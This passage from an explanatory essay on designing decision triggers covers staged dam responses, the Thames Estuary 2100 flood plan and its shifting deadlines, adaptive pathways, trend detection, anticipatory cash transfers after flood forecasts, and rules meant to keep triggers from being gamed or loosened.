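The steps still cost $2 million in total, but each now has its own line. At a probability of 0.3 percent, an owner with a single line does nothing and faces an expected loss of $1.5 million. With graded steps, the owner spends $410,000 and cuts the expected loss to $600,000, for a total of about $1 million. At 0.6 percent, an owner with a single line spends the whole $2 million, while the graded plan costs $1.6 million on average. Grading lowers the expected total on both sides of the old line. It also postpones the most expensive step, because partial lowering has already removed much of the danger.

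The early steps can also shorten the lead time. If a crew on standby can empty the reservoir in 4 weeks instead of 8, the last line can safely be set higher. False alarms at the lowest line cost $10,000 each, so the operators can afford many of them.

People may take the cheap steps instead of the expensive one. In Somalia, little aid arrived before the last phase of the famine scale, even though the scale was graded. Partly lowering the reservoir also reduces the seepage reading, which can make the final step look unnecessary. Each stage therefore needs its own written line and its own funding, and the engineer has to recalculate the later lines for a half-empty reservoir.

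### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates in east London, closes to keep storm tides out of the city. In 2012 the Environment Agency, the public body that runs the barrier, first published its plan to protect London for the rest of the century. According to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's review of the plan's first ten years, the estuary's defences protect 1.42 million people.

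*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the few lines the plan depends on. Two of them use the water level with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in any year, measured in metres above the national reference height.

| Work | Finish before | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | The 0.1% water level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
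| Raise the walls upstream | The barrier has to close 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier | The 0.1% water level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |

An ordinary trigger starts the response when the indicator reaches the line, but when the response requires construction, the work has to be finished by then. Planners project when the indicator will reach the line and subtract the time needed for planning and construction to get a date for the decision. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, call this the decision point. If monitoring shows the water rising faster than expected, the decision point comes earlier.

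The Environment Agency checks ten indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the barrier's operations, the number of people at risk and attitudes to flooding. The reviews change only the dates, not the required heights of the walls. This is sensible because engineers can design for a fixed height and nobody can quietly lower a wall to save money, although the work could still be postponed.

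The first full revision, in 2023, brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward by 15 years. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, it also moved the decision about the barrier from 2050 to 2040. The date when London would need the new defences had not changed, but the planners now allowed 30 years instead of 20 between decision and completion, to leave enough time for planning and approval. They also raised the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Those walls have a deadline of 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030, even before allowing any time for construction.

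### A decision that may already be late

In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A replacement could take 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. With a 30-year build, the decision would be needed between 2020 and 2030. If the officials are right, a decision in 2040 would come 10 to 20 years too late.

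The date is earlier because the gates close more often than expected, which wears them out. The plan's line for replacing the barrier is a water level, which doesn't measure wear. The gates could become unreliable while the 0.1 percent level is still well below 6.5 m. The plan does track closures, but exceeding its limit of 50 a year prompts work on the upstream walls, which would let the barrier stay open on more high tides.

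That remedy may also be late. The Financial Times report projects that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the walls. Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some in the Environment Agency doubt the walls are feasible, because so many landowners would have to cooperate.

All of this comes from officials speaking to one newspaper. Publicly, the Environment Agency said only that it was assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the barrier. Still, the episode shows the weakness of setting a decision date by counting back from a projected date. Errors in the projection or the estimated construction time make the decision date wrong too, and here both estimates seem to have been too optimistic.

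### Plans that can change course

The Thames plan is an early example of *adaptive pathways*. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed the approach further in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as a case study. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goals. They then draw a diagram, similar to a metro map, of the other measures they could switch to at that point. The conditions are fixed, but when they occur depends on how fast the world changes.

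Suppose a wall can cope with another 40 cm of sea-level rise and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises 3.6 mm a year, the wall lasts 111 years, and the city has to decide to replace it by the time the sea has risen 29 cm. At 10 mm a year, the wall lasts 40 years, and the decision is due at 10 cm. A plan that sets only a sea level or only a date for the decision will be wrong in one of these cases.

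For the Thames, Reeder and Ranger describe routes that cover everything from the most likely rise in extreme water levels, 90 cm by 2100, to a deliberately pessimistic 4.2 m. Improving the existing barrier would be enough for a rise of up to about 2.3 m. Beyond that, London would need a different kind of structure. Scientists later cut the pessimistic figure to 2.7 m, but the planners' recommendations for the near future did not change. The revision would have been very expensive for anyone who had committed to a single design for 4.2 m.

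However, Reeder and Ranger acknowledge that postponing a large project can leave people exposed or require costly repairs to old structures. London was also fortunate that the barrier already gave a high level of protection and that raising existing walls was a fairly cheap way to gain time. A city with poor defences has much less to gain from keeping its options open. No one can yet say how well the approach works, because the most expensive decision in the Thames plan still lies ahead and we can't observe how London would have fared under an ordinary plan.

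### Telling a trend from a bad year

From mid-2013 to mid-2014, the Thames Barrier closed 50 times. That would have triggered the plan if its line were 50 closures in any one year, but the line is an average. Up to 2020, the barrier had closed more than ten times in only two other years, 24 times in one and 20 in the other. The Environment Agency's 2021 review found no statistically significant increase in closures. It also found that 93 percent of the river flows it analysed had increased over 30 years, but could not determine whether this was a lasting change or chance.

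Sea level gives a clearer signal. At Southend it rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, and by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. But even here a change of pace takes a long time to confirm. If yearly averages scatter around a steady trend with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of a slope fitted to *n* years is roughly

σ√(12/*n*³)

Suppose σ is 30 mm. After 10 years the standard error is 3.3 mm a year, larger than the 2.2 mm a year difference between the old pace and the new one. That difference reaches two standard errors after about 21 years, or later if high years tend to follow high years. A planner who waited for this much proof before starting a 30-year project would finish half a century after the sea began to rise faster.

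The planners therefore rely on projections as well as measurements. To predict closures, they used to project only the average height of the highest regular tides. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a newer model that simulates many possible futures, combining sea level with storm surges, river flow and the tidal cycles that raise and lower high tides over several years. At the peak of a cycle, closures can become too frequent well before the long-term average suggests they will. Because of this and newer climate data, the deadline for the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050.

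The model also has to allow for false alarms. When forecasters aren't sure how high a tide will be, the operators close the barrier to be safe, and every unnecessary closure leaves less time for maintenance. The plan assumes that by 2040 forecasts will always be accurate to within 20 cm. If they aren't, the upstream walls may have to be raised sooner. Better forecasts are unusually good value because they would postpone this large construction project.

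The 2021 review also shows an honest reason to redraw a date. Researchers had recalculated the starting level for storm tides and found it lower than the plan had assumed. That alone could have allowed a later deadline for the downstream walls, even though the projected rise had increased. The starting level for ordinary high tides was higher than assumed, which pointed to an earlier deadline upstream. Because the corrections pointed in opposite directions, it is hard to suspect the planners of looking for an excuse. The 2023 update moved only the upstream deadline and left the downstream one at 2040.

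### Paying before the flood arrives

Relief agencies can act much faster than builders, but they used to wait for a disaster before releasing money. Under *anticipatory action*, they agree beforehand which forecast will trigger payment, who will get the money and what it is for.

The United Nations tried this in Bangladesh in 2020, with a two-stage trigger. Preparations would start when a global flood model gave more than a 50 percent chance of a one-in-five-year flood on the Jamuna river. Payments would follow if Bangladesh's five-day forecast put the water at least 85 cm above the official danger level. The model crossed the first threshold on 4 July, and the national forecast crossed the second on 11 July. The UN's emergency fund provided about $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent households around $53 each, mostly before the water peaked.

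Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues evaluated the payments in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021). Households that received the cash were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better than similar households that had not been paid, and they had lost fewer assets and borrowed less on expensive terms. These are good results for $53. But the cash was not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The main comparison was also between cash and no cash, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying early.

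A later experiment in northeast Nigeria addressed that question directly by randomly assigning households to receive cash either before or after the floods peaked. *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (Bedru Balana and colleagues, 2023) reports that those paid beforehand did more to prepare and invested more in productive assets. This is better evidence for acting on a forecast, though it comes from one region and one flood season.

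In both places the flood came, so neither study measured the cost of a false alarm. That cost depends heavily on what the agency hands out. Suppose a dollar paid before a flood does as much good as $1.50 paid afterwards, and a dollar paid to a poor household when no flood comes does 60 cents' worth of good compared with keeping it for another emergency. Paying early is then worthwhile when

1.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) > 1

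which means a forecast probability above 44 percent. If the agency distributes sandbags, which are useless without a flood, the line rises to 67 percent. Cash to poor people is therefore a forgiving response to an uncertain forecast. The figures are invented, but an agency could estimate its own, and it would need trials that also follow households after false alarms.

The Bangladeshi trigger also had stages. If the five-day forecast had stayed below its threshold, the agencies would have lost only the cost of preparing.

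### Rules for a trigger that has to last

A trigger should use several indicators that fail for different reasons, which protects against drift and gaming. Silt in the weir, for example, doesn't affect a pressure gauge inside the embankment. Suppose three indicators each detect 70 percent of weak dams and each give a false alarm at 5 percent of sound ones. If their errors are independent, a rule that acts when any two agree detects 78 percent and gives false alarms at 0.7 percent, better than a single indicator on both counts. Acting on any one of them detects 97 percent but raises false alarms to 14 percent, which may still be worth accepting where somebody has a reason to game the readings. These figures are less reliable if the indicators' errors overlap, as the bank capital ratios did.

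The trigger should also include a date. An engineer can write that the owner will drill into the embankment when seepage reaches 80 or in ten years' time, whichever comes first. The date still prompts the drilling if the indicator has stopped responding to the danger. The Thames plan does this on a large scale, setting years for decisions as well as thresholds for water levels and closures. No trial seems to have compared triggers with and without dates, so the case for this rule rests on reasoning, though the reasoning is strong.

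A named person should have to act, or explain in writing why not. The bystander experiments support this indirectly, because people were slower to respond when somebody else might do so. The person also needs the power and money to act. The Thames plan gives most tasks to a named body, but the Environment Agency maintains only 12 percent of the roughly 3,000 fixed defences in the estuary. In London, an 1879 law lets the agency repair a neglected wall and bill the owner. Farther out, it has no express power to make owners do the work, so it has little means of enforcing their deadlines.

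Reviews should take place before the reading is near the line. At the dam, this could mean every five years, plus an extra review when seepage first passes 60. The owner can then correct the line for an ageing core without raising suspicion that the cost of lowering the reservoir prompted the change. Anthropic's rewritten commitment shows how much suspicion a revision attracts when the old rule was close to requiring action. The Thames reviews show that regular revision is practical, but not that it prevents evasion, because the dates that changed in 2023 moved in the inconvenient direction.

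Finally, loosening a line should take more evidence than tightening it, because the two mistakes seldom cost the same. In the table of 100,000 dams, moving the line from 80 to 100 costs the owners about $9 billion a season if 1 dam in 1,000 is weak. If weak dams are ten times rarer than that, keeping the line at 80 wastes about $4.5 billion. The owners should therefore loosen the line only if they are at least two-thirds sure that the dams are that much safer. Loosening should still be possible, though. If a line could only tighten, any restriction caused by a measurement error would become permanent, and people would start looking for ways around it.

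Nobody seems to have tested whether a higher burden of proof makes organisations more honest, and an organisation that judges its own evidence can convince itself that it is two-thirds sure of almost anything. An outside reviewer would help, as would letting a tighter line take effect at once but a looser one only after a delay, such as a year. An owner whose reading is already at 105 would then gain nothing by loosening the line and would have to start lowering the reservoir.
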